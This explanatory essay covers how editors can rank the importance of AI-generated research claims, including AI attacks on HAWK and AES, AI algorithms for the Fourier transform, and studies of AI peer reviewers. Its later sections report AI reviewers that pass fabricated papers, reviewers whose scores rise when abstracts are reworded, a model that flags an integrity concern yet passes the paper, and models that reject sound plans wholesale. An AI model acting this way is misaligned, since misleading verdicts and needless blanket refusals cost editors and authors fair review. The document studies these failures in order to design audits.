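HAWK produces digital signatures, which let a recipient confirm who sent a message. A large quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the standards institute NIST asked for additional schemes that could resist such an attack. HAWK had survived two years of expert review and reached the third round of NIST's selection process.

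The scheme's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the grid could attack the scheme. They had not determined whether HAWK's grid had a symmetry that an attacker could find, and Mythos then found one.

Cryptographers measure security in bits, where *n* bits means the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. The new attack roughly halves the number of bits. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected number of operations fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The server that now recovers a HAWK-256 key in under four hours would previously have needed about 28,000 years, assuming both estimates count the same operations.

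Halving the bits of security also does more damage to larger keys. A 100-bit scheme would lose a factor of 2⁵⁰, and a 200-bit scheme would lose a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. The AES attack gives only a fixed speed-up of a few hundred times.

The larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack, and the designers could restore the lost security by doubling the key size. But people were interested in HAWK because it was efficient, and larger keys would remove much of that advantage. Matthew Green wrote on Cryptography Engineering that HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard and now very likely would not. The attack does not affect Falcon, a related scheme that is already being standardized, or NIST's other candidates.

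### How the company, the experts and the press ranked the attacks

Anthropic acknowledged that no production software would have to change. It wrote that one attack was on HAWK, which nobody had deployed, and that the other did not break full AES. It called both attacks "expected results", because NIST invites people to look for weaknesses in its candidates and cryptographers had attacked reduced versions of AES for years. But it also described both as "substantial research advances", without saying which was more important.

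On Cryptography Engineering, Green called the HAWK attack "very meaningful" and the AES attack "much, much less interesting", describing the latter as a small improvement on work from 2013. Green still thought the AES techniques were worth studying. Thomas Espitau, a cryptographer at the security company PQShield who has published research on HAWK, said the HAWK attack might be the year's most significant result in the study of breaking ciphers.

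Espitau spoke to Live Science for its article *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption*. That headline is about AES, and the full version ends with "is your data under threat?" The article answers no in its first sentence and later suggests that HAWK may be the more significant result. The technology site it-daily used the headline "AI model cracks encryption schemes", which is true only of weakened versions. People who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that AES was the more important story, or that someone had broken it.

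CyberScoop's subheading called the work "a major breakthrough for AI-driven cryptanalysis". That is easier to defend, because it is about what AI can do, not how safe a cipher is. Anthropic says that only a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. The AES attack can therefore be important evidence to someone forecasting AI progress and still be a minor result to an editor at a cryptography journal.

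The result is also limited as evidence about AI. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, told Live Science that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a scheme like HAWK. Faux thinks that finding something they had missed mostly shows how little review the scheme had received, and expects AI to be more useful for examining the thousands of ciphers that nobody has had time to study. The attack still halves HAWK's security, even if it was easy to miss.

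A commenter on Green's post who works in applied cryptography judges results mainly by how much they matter in practice and how new their ideas are. The HAWK attack rates well on practical importance but mostly combines known tools. The AES attack has no practical value but contains a new technique.

The commenter expects AI to make results without new ideas less valuable. If a model can combine two known protocols and write a good paper about it in a few hours, conferences will receive a flood of such papers. This is partly right, because publishing a result changes less if anyone who needs it can easily generate it. But an editor shouldn't treat a result as unimportant because it looks easy afterward. The tools for the HAWK attack had been available throughout the two years of review, and nobody had put them together.

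### A tiny gain that broke an accepted limit

A very small improvement can also matter a great deal. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies, and phones, MRI scanners and audio software compute it constantly. They use the fast Fourier transform (FFT), a method from 1965 whose number of steps for *n* samples grows like n × log n. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose step count grows like n × (log n)^(1 − ε), where ε is 10⁻¹³.

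For a million samples, log *n* is about 20 (using logarithms to base 2). The new algorithm saves a factor of 20^ε, which is about 1.0000000000003. To save half of the steps, *n* would need 2^(10¹³) binary digits, and writing out that count would take about three trillion decimal digits. These figures also ignore constant factors, which could easily make the new algorithm slower.

The algorithm described in *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) offers a tiny gain, far less impressive in size than making an attack on AES hundreds of times faster. Cook wrote that the algorithm was of "absolutely no practical value, for now", but also called the result amazing. People had thought that n log n was the best anyone could do, and the result showed that it wasn't. Cook suggested that the gain might grow.

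The same release contained a similar algorithm for multiplying whole numbers of *n* digits, where the belief in a limit was especially strong. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen had conjectured that n log n was the best possible, and nearly 50 years later, in 2019, David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven announced an algorithm that reached this limit (UNSW's *David Harvey* (2019) tells the history). Other researchers had proved that nobody could do better if a certain conjecture about sending data through networks was true, as cp4space's *Complexity of integer multiplication almost solved* explains. The algorithm in the release does better, so it also implies that the network conjecture is false.

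For multiplication, ε is only 2⁻¹⁸². Many people online made fun of the number, but Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, called the improvement "gobsmackingly enormous" and the exact value of ε irrelevant. The history of the problem explains why:

| Year | Number of steps grows like |
|---|---|
| 1971 | n × log n × log log n |
| 2019 | n × log n |
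| 2026 | n × (log n)^(1 − ε) |

All the progress between 1971 and 2019 removed a factor of log log n, which we can call x. The new algorithm removes a further factor of (log n)^ε, which equals 2^(εx). This eventually outgrows x, however small ε is. With ε at 2⁻¹⁸², that happens only when x is around 2¹⁹⁰, so the new algorithm will never help anyone multiply two actual numbers. But researchers who study the limits of computation want to know what happens as n grows without end, and for them the gain is larger than all the progress of the previous half-century.

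Harvey wrote this after spending two weeks on the argument and understanding only a small part of it. Judging how much a statement would matter if true is often much quicker than checking it, so an editor can ask a specialist about importance first and arrange a full check only if the answer justifies one.

Cook suggested that the gain might grow, and within seven weeks it did. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the Fourier transform needs about n × √(log n) steps in the standard theoretical model, where each step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that this changes very little in practice. For a million samples, log n is about 20 and √(log n) is about 4.5, so the number of steps would fall by a factor of at most four or five, again before constant factors. The model also ignores the time spent moving data,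 which is most of the running time of real programs, so scanners and audio software will keep using the FFT.

The November result is important to theorists because it improves on the FFT by far more than the October algorithm did and proves that no method of this type can do much better. Since the 1970s, researchers had been trying to prove that some specific calculation of this kind needs more than a fixed number of steps per input, but they had succeeded only by restricting the methods allowed. The November proof has no such restrictions.

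In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) said that people who dwelt on the lack of practical use did not understand how mathematics progresses. The October algorithms were among OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and Aaronson expected mathematicians who understood the manuscripts' new ideas to find practical uses for some of them. That may be right, but anyone can say the same of a minor result. The stronger argument for the October algorithms is that they contradicted something experts believed. The AES attack contradicted no such belief, because nothing cryptographers believed about the full cipher depended on the speed of the older attack.

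### Four questions and a rating

An editor can judge the importance of a result by asking four questions.

1. What is it better than? The HAWK attack is 67 million times cheaper than the previous best attack on the smallest version. The Fourier algorithm of October is barely better than the FFT, but the FFT had seemed impossible to beat.
2. Under what conditions does it hold? The AES attack works on 7 of the 10 rounds and only with an impossible number of messages.
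3. Who would care? The October algorithm matters to theorists but not to people who design scanners.
4. What would those people now do differently? NIST would probably choose a different signature scheme.

Leaving out one condition can turn a claim into a much bigger one. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Liu writes that this result is less interesting than the same result without a force, and that experts expected it to be much easier to prove. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the result without a force. A summary of OpenAI's proof that left out the force would have claimed this more important result two months before their announcement.

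The question about what people would do differently is the hardest to answer with vague praise, because the answer has to include a person and an action. "This has broad implications for security" doesn't answer it. "NIST will probably drop HAWK" does, and other people can later check whether it happened. The answers can be turned into a rating from 0 to 4:

| Rating | What changes if the result is correct |
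|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody believes or does anything different |
| 1 | Specialists in this exact question update a figure or learn a new technique |
| 2 | People working on the subject change a decision, such as which design to use |
| 3 | A whole field gives up an accepted belief or changes a common practice |
| 4 | A question that shaped a field for generations is settled, or several fields change |

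The same result can get different ratings from different audiences:

| Result | Audience | What changes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented learning-rate study | People who train neural networks | Nothing | 0 |
| AES attack | People who use AES | Nothing | 0 |
| AES attack | Cryptographers who study AES | They have a faster attack on 7 rounds and a new technique | 1 |
| HAWK attack | NIST and HAWK's designers | They probably have to drop or redesign the scheme | 2 |
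| October Fourier algorithm | Engineers | Nothing | 0 |
| October Fourier algorithm | Theorists | They stop treating n log n as the limit | 3 |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians | They can rely on results that had assumed it | 4 |

Experts could dispute some of these ratings. For example, Espitau might give the HAWK attack a 3. A 2 seems more accurate because the attack affects only one scheme, but it would deserve a higher rating if millions of people already used HAWK. A journal's rating should usually reflect how much the result matters to its readers. Someone other than the author should assign the rating, as with the severity of a bug.

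The scale works best for results with immediate effects. A technique rated 1 today could become essential to someone else's work in ten years, and nobody can reliably predict which techniques will. A low-rated claim should therefore stay open at the back of the queue. The editor should record the reason for the rating so that a later reader can see whether it still applies.

### Google DeepMind's levels for mathematics

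Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose a scale for mathematics done with AI. It rates the importance of a result separately from how much of the work the AI did. The levels of importance are:

| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for a student competition or a doctoral exercise |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but below the standard of a professional research paper |
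| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a respectable research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Publishable in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of importance to a whole generation, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

A letter describes the AI's part in the result. H means people did the main mathematical work, C means people and AI both made essential contributions, and A means the AI did essentially all of the work. A result is still rated H if a conversation with a model leads a mathematician to a key idea but the model contributes no mathematics.

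Feng and colleagues rated their own work this way. They gave A0 to Aletheia's answers to Erdős Problems 652, 654 and 1040, and A1 to its answer to Problem 1051. They gave A2 to a paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. The paper calculates certain constants in arithmetic geometry that human researchers had been able to find only in some cases. They gave none of their results a 3 or a 4, and in early 2026 they knew of no autonomous result that came close to a 3.

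That had changed by the end of the year. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture would probably rate a 3, because many mathematicians consider it worthy of a top journal. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would clearly rate a 4.

Rating the AI's part separately helps readers distinguish progress in AI from progress in mathematics. Feng and colleagues describe their autonomous results as milestones for AI but not major advances in mathematics. They also warn that mathematicians have a reason to exaggerate what AI contributed to their work, since doing so brings them more publicity. For results that depended on AI, they suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and answers so that readers can judge the AI's part.

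The scale's main weakness for triage is that Level 2 is so broad. Feng and colleagues made it cover the vast majority of papers by professional mathematicians, from very minor ones to extremely influential ones, because they wanted to avoid arguments about the value of human research. That is sensible for telling the public what AI has achieved. But if 50 of the 60 claims in a queue are at Level 2, an editor can't use the scale to decide which of them to send to a specialist first. The editor could separate many of them by asking who would do something differently because of the result.

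The lower levels also depend partly on technique. The HAWK attack used familiar tools, so a strict reader might give it a low level even though it could end the scheme's chances. Mathematicians do know roughly what a good journal will accept, though, and largely agree on the best five, whereas predicting how a result will change what people do takes more guesswork. Other fields may not agree on their top journals, which would make Level 3 harder to apply.

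Feng and colleagues offer their scale as a starting point and stress that only experts in the relevant area can assign a level. They mention a similar scale from Epoch AI, which rates open problems as "moderately interesting", "solid result", "major advance" or "breakthrough". An advantage of rating problems is that experts can do it before anyone has a solution to promote.

### Research ideas before and after the work

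Some claims of importance are made before there is any result, as when a research agent proposes an experiment and explains why it would be a major advance. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such proposals hold up when people carry them out.

The researchers started with ideas for research on language models that reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written some, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others. The researchers randomly assigned 43 ideas, 19 human and 24 AI, to 43 people with research experience, who did not know where the ideas came from. Each person spent about 100 hours running the experiments and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing which ideas were AI-generated.

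| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before they were carried out, but lower on every measure afterward. Their overall score fell by 1.98 points, compared with 0.63 for the human ideas, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The human ideas' final lead could be, since there were only 43 projects. The study therefore shows that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that the human ideas were better.

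The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. When they had only the proposal, they often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed a significant improvement. When they read the finished papers, nearly all the reviewers considered how well the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which they had almost entirely overlooked before.

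Some proposals also included more work than the researchers could do. One AI idea involved asking native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, and a reviewer said this could be a major contribution. The person who carried out the idea used a language model instead, and a reviewer criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. But when Si and colleagues left these six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

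The people who carried out AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on them, compared with 113 hours for human ideas. Poorer work probably doesn't explain the result, though, because reviewers gave both groups similar scores for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the idea.

The ideas were all about prompting language models, and the model that generated the AI ideas is now old. In their survey, Kong and colleagues still list ideas that weaken when people try them as a problem of AI research. But they didn't run a new test, so current models may do better.

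An editor who receives a proposal should ask how much the result would matter if the experiment succeeded and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an idea would deserve an 8 out of 10 if it worked and a 3 if it didn't, and it has a 30 percent chance of working. Its expected score is 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3, or 4.5. A reviewer who assumes that it will work gives it an 8. If the experiment is easy to run, the editor can ask the author to run it first, then rate the result instead of the proposal.

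### Rewriting a headline

The headline in Live Science said that AI had found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption systems. An editor can correct it by using the answers to the four questions. The attack applies to 7 of the 10 rounds, so the headline should refer to a weakened version of AES. Earlier attacks on 7 rounds already existed, so the AI made an attack faster and did not discover that one was possible. Nobody can carry out the new attack either, so there is no reason to ask whether readers' data is under threat. The corrected headline would be:

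"AI speeds up an impractical attack on a weakened version of AES"

This is accurate, but few people outside cryptography would have a reason to read the article. A headline about HAWK would describe the more important result, as long as it made clear that HAWK was only a proposal and that NIST had not yet decided what to do:

"AI finds flaw that could keep a proposed signature scheme from becoming a standard"

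## Using AI models to do the triage

If AI systems write claims faster than people can read them, other AI systems might be able to sort them. In June 2026, QED Science announced that its system had scored 57,455 biology preprints. At an hour each, reading them would take one person nearly 29 working years. Some peer reviewers already use models to write their reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detector classified 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews at the 2026 ICLR conference as AI-generated.

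### Judging a plan before the results are in

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a planned experiment can test its hypothesis before anyone runs it. The researchers started with 35,209 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and kept papers whose reviewers largely agreed on soundness. They counted papers with high average soundness scores as sound and those with low scores as unsound, and dropped the ones in between. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and a second step compared the extract with the original. This left 641 sound plans and 458 unsound ones.

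Twelve models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged the plans. On average they approved 92 percent of the sound plans, but also 74 percent of the unsound ones. At those rates, a screen given 10 sound plans and 90 unsound ones would pass about 9 of the sound plans and 67 of the unsound ones.

Stricter instructions shifted the models' errors from approving unsound plans to rejecting sound ones. When told to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20 percent of the unsound plans, but also only 36 percent of the sound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 plans.

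The labels came from reviewers who had read the finished papers, so some plans may have been labeled unsound because of problems that appeared only in the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models were given. The models still approved 65 percent of the plans that these researchers considered unsound.

The published percentages also make it possible to compare the researchers with the models on those 327 plans, using the original reviewers' labels as the standard:

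| Judge | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 8% | 58% |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary instructions | 65% | 84% |
| Average of 12 models, strict instructions | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary instructions | 27% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict instructions | 19% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, strict instructions | 8% | 26% |

The researchers were strict too, but they approved more than twice as many sound plans as Gemini 3.1 Pro and about the same share of unsound ones. No model beat them on both measures. Only one researcher judged each plan, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

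Models do notice gross faults, but they miss subtler ones. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound plans so that the experiments plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 percent to 1 percent. All twelve models tested are older than the best ones of late 2026, which may do better. The test also covers only machine learning, and only whether a plan is sound, not whether the answer would be important.

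### Reviewers that respond to presentation

In July 2026, Science News published Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. Several experiments support that headline, though none used the strongest models now available.

The most extreme case is *BadScientist*, in which Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers about experiments that never took place and had three older OpenAI models review them. They set the passing score so that the models would accept real papers at about ICLR's rate of 32 percent. Between 32 and 67 percent of the invented papers passed, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them. With a slightly lower passing score, the highest figure was 82 percent.

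Sometimes a reviewing model flagged a problem and passed the paper anyway. One of the three, o4-mini, seldom raised concerns about integrity, and when it did, it still gave the paper a passing score at least half the time. The researchers then told the models to look for fabrication in a set of 50 real papers and 50 invented ones. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57 to 86 percent, but the share that passed also rose, from 28 to 44 percent. The best of the three models correctly distinguished real papers from invented ones 67 percent of the time, and the other two did about as well as chance.

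These reviewers were weak by current standards, and they saw only the text. Luo and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model needs the logs and code to do much better than chance. The study included no human reviewers, who might also have passed many of the invented papers.

In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded only the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers. For about 38 percent of the papers, at least one of three kinds of rewording produced a statistically significant rise in the AI reviewers' scores. With three tries per paper, chance could explain such a rise for at most about 15 percent of the papers. Where the rewording worked, scores on a ten-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini, both of which are small, cheap models.

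Ratings for soundness and significance went up too, although the experiments were the same. An editor who sorted claims by these ratings would partly be sorting them by how well the abstracts were written.

Baumann and colleagues tested somewhat larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automatically rewriting 60 ICLR papers, with no new experiments, raised the scores by 0.45 points on average. Most of the changes were stylistic, and the more substantial ones were mostly invented interpretations of the results. Part of the increase could still be a fair reward for clearer writing.

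In the study, AI reviewers also agreed with each other much more than with people. The correlation between two AI scores for the same paper was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. Asking three models about a claim therefore doesn't give an editor three independent opinions, since wording that misleads one will often mislead the others.

Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher human score about 82 percent of the time and the higher AI score 71 percent of the time. The committee had both kinds of review for these papers, so this shows which scores its decisions followed more closely, but not which scores better reflected the papers' quality.

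### Reviews that editors prefer

The newest evidence is much more favorable to the models. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with well-paid experts' reviews that editors and authors had judged unusually good. They report that the AI reviews were better "by every measure we could construct".

*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former journal editors usually preferred the AI review when they compared reviews blind. A Chinese news report, *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (新智元, 2026), adds that the study covered 124 papers and that three former editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. The editors' choices are better evidence because an AI judge may favor text written by a similar model, but three editors are very few.

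Other comparisons are less one-sided. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, though, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human reviews on five of seven criteria. The AAAI conference added an AI review to each of 22,977 papers in its 2026 cycle. In a survey afterward, respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but they also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and more nitpicking.

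A model can write an excellent review and still screen papers poorly. The editors in King and Worthington's study compared the text of reviews, but screening depends on the verdict. *BadScientist* showed that a model can describe a serious problem and then recommend acceptance. For now, an editor can get more from a model's comments, which point to specific things to check, than from its score.

### A ranking of 57,455 preprints

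QED Science published its AI system's scores as a ranking called "The 1%", which lists the 574 preprints rated highest among those submitted to the biology server bioRxiv between May 2025 and April 2026 (QED Science, 2026). The system hides the authors' names and institutions, breaks each paper into claims and has AI agents assess the evidence for them. The QED Score combines originality and validity, so it covers two of the four triage questions. It has no separate rating for significance, yet the company describes the list as "the most exceptional life science preprints".

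*Does your paper really suck?* (Booeshaghi, 2026) examines the company's evidence, which compares the QED Score with journal rank, a measure based on how often other papers cite the journal. One test used 975 published papers that experts had labeled "Limited", "Satisfactory" or "Strong". Given one "Limited" paper and one better paper, the QED Score would put them in the right order about 86 percent of the time and journal rank about 80 percent. In another comparison using the same labels, the figures were nearly equal, at 78.2 and 77.4 percent.

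The company also showed experts 100 cases in which its score and the journal's rank disagreed. According to Spichak's *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, the experts reached a confident verdict in 70 cases and agreed with the QED Score in just over 64 percent of those. The company's announcement gives the figure as 75 percent. At 64 percent, the experts sided with the score about 45 times and with the journal about 25 times. This is modest evidence that the score beats journal rank when the two disagree, but little evidence that these 574 papers are the best of 57,455, because picking the best would require telling excellent papers from very good ones.

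In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman objects that nearly everyone already considers journal rank a poor measure of quality, so beating it proves little. The company also chose the papers and the experts for its own tests and keeps the method secret. Oded Rechavi, a co-founder, replied that the code is proprietary.

Blekhman also counted the authors' institutions and found well-known ones at the top, with nine of the first ten in the United States. Blekhman concluded that the list reflects prestige, which was not supposed to affect it. Rechavi answered that these institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are likely to do better work. The list is consistent with both explanations. Hiding the names doesn't settle which is right, because a large and expensive set of experiments can still reveal that the work came from a rich laboratory.

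Booeshaghi ran the company's report on the score through its own tool, which gave the report 46 out of 100. This proves little, because the tool was built for biology papers. Rechavi conceded that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it". A score like this could reasonably help someone decide what to read first. The greater danger, as Blekhman points out, is that funders and hiring committees will use it to decide which papers to skip.

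### What checks for rigor can establish

Even a perfectly accurate check may not tell an editor which research is better. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) separates two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, for example whether its references exist and its code produces the reported numbers. A paper that fails has a real problem, but one that passes may still be wrong or trivial. Epistemic filtering uses signs of rigor, such as successful replication, to decide which papers have more scientific value.

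Hullman examined 23 papers that proposed signs for AI reviewers to look for. Hullman writes that the papers often argue that a sign is necessary for good science when they have shown only that a model can detect it.

Replication is an imperfect test of whether a claimed improvement is real. If some of the test data has leaked into a model's training data, the model can outscore other models every time someone repeats the experiment, even though the claimed improvement is false. A real improvement can also fail to replicate because the test was too small or noisy.

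Another popular check is to repeat an analysis in many different ways. When several teams used the same data to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, their conclusions varied with their choices about how to analyze it. An AI system could run thousands of such variations. But if 80 percent of them showed an effect, that would not mean the effect had an 80 percent chance of being real, because someone chose which variations to include, and the variations may share a flaw.

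Some researchers also want journals to require preregistration, in which scientists publish their analysis plan before collecting data. This helps readers see which results the authors predicted, but a strict requirement would penalize exploratory work, which is how much of machine learning advances.

The invented study of two learning rates would do well on most of these checks, even though it is unimportant. Important work can also do badly on them. Hullman notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system was at first less accurate than the Earth-centered model it eventually replaced.

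Authors will produce more of whatever a filter rewards. Baumann and colleagues want venues to keep AI reviewers out of acceptance decisions until the reviewers resist manipulation. Hullman thinks no reviewer that relies on indirect signs will ever fully resist it, and proposes instead writing down what each check is meant to show, which decision it affects, when it misleads and how authors may adapt to it. Leaving the final decision to a person isn't enough, because busy people tend to accept warnings they have no time to verify.

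This argument is stronger against automatic rejection than against using such checks to order a queue. An overloaded editor has to choose what to read first, and the usual alternatives, such as the author's reputation, are also indirect signs. Hullman's written record is useful in either case. For missing raw data, it might include an instruction for the editor to ask for the files, with notes that some authors can't share them for privacy reasons and that a dishonest author may generate fake ones.

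### Tasks whose answers a person can check

Models are most useful for triage when a person can quickly confirm what they find.

| Task | Evidence so far | How a person confirms the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a number to the code | Experts confirmed 142 of the 144 mismatches a coding agent reported | Open the file |
| Search for earlier work | GPT-5 found forgotten solutions to Erdős problems | Read the earlier paper |
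| Build a reproducer | 41 of OSS-Scanner's 45 findings pointed to a real problem in curl | Run it |
| Find objective errors | GPT-6 Astra's answers exposed mistakes in physicists' own solutions | Check the disputed step |
| Judge importance | Claude rated 91.5% of a set of software flaws high or critical, and maintainers 51.3% | No quick way |

Searching for errors still produces false alarms. Baumann and colleagues cite 2025 false-alarm rates as high as 35 percent for tools that look for mistakes in papers. A false alarm wastes a few minutes if the model's output identifies the equation or line of code, and much longer if it includes only a general complaint that the method seems weak.

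A model's report that it found no earlier paper and no mistake is harder to confirm than a specific finding, because there is nothing to open or run. Such a report should therefore count for little, though a specific finding can change what happens to a claim.

People aren't good at predicting importance either. Baumann and colleagues cite a study of accepted conference papers that found no correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations. A model might therefore be useful without being very accurate, but nobody has shown that current models judge importance as well as the specialists who would use a result. A model can still collect the facts those specialists need. For the AES attack, it could report how many rounds earlier attacks had reached and how many chosen messages the new one needs, so that a cryptographer could judge the attack's importance in minutes.

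### Who does what

A journal can run these checks automatically on every new claim:

- confirm that the logs, code and raw outputs are there, and that the references exist;
- trace the main numbers to the files;
- run the reproducer or the proof checker;
- search the literature and the rest of the queue for the same result;
- list specific errors, each with its location.

The checks should add notes to the claim and may change its place in the queue. A named person should sign any decision to close the claim, any rating of its importance and any accusation of misconduct. That person should rate the claim before seeing the model's opinion, since a score is hard to ignore once seen.

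Jiang and colleagues recommend accepting a paper with an integrity warning only if a senior reviewer overrides the warning. This would prevent a problem they found, where a model flagged a concern and then passed the paper. They also want authors to be able to appeal, because a warning is only a reason to look more closely. Baumann and colleagues add that conferences should publish the model version and instructions they use. Publishing the instructions makes them easier to exploit, but it also lets outsiders test the system.

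Signing off on a model's recommendations can easily become a formality. If the model recommends closing 640 claims, a person who spends two minutes on each will finish in about 21 hours and will have checked almost nothing. The journal needs another way to find the model's mistakes.

### Auditing what the screen rejected

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 claims, 100 of them important. The model closes 640, including 10 important ones, and specialists spend 40 hours on each of the remaining 360, or 14,400 hours. To audit the model, the editors draw 60 of the closed claims at random and mix them with new submissions, so that readers don't know which are which. A reader spends an hour on each claim and sends the promising ones to a specialist. If the readers pass 90 percent of important claims and 30 percent of the rest, as in the earlier example, about 18 of the 60 will get the full 40-hour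 check. The audit will take about 780 hours, which adds about 5 percent to the specialists' 14,400.

The audit has nearly a 60 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 important claims that the model wrongly closed. If the model had wrongly closed 50, the chance would be about 99 percent. An audit of this size can therefore reveal a screen that loses many important claims, but finding none doesn't show that the screen is good.

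Editors can learn more from the same effort by sampling borderline claims more heavily. If 100 of the 640 were close to the cutoff, the editors could read 30 of these and 30 of the other 540. Each borderline claim they read would then represent about 3.3 claims, and each of the others would represent 18. If they found two important claims in the first group and none in the second, their best estimate would be about seven lost claims. They shouldn't skip the second group, because a model can be confidently wrong about an unusual idea.

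Planting claims of known value is a more direct test. The editors could add 50 recent results that specialists already consider important, rewritten in the style of ordinary submissions. If the model closes five, its false-dismissal rate is about 10 percent, though with only 50 claims the true rate could plausibly be from 3 to 22 percent. The results have to be newer than the model's training data, or it may recognize them. They also won't be quite like real submissions, since specialists saw their importance without much trouble.

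The editors can test whether presentation affects the model's verdict by submitting some claims twice, once in the author's words and once in a plain rewrite with the same evidence. The verdict should be the same both times.

The editors should repeat all these tests whenever the model or its instructions change. In *SoundnessBench*, changing the instructions was enough to turn GPT-5.4 from a fairly balanced judge into one that rejected everything. If an audit finds more lost claims than the journal is willing to accept, they should reopen the whole batch, not just the claims they sampled.
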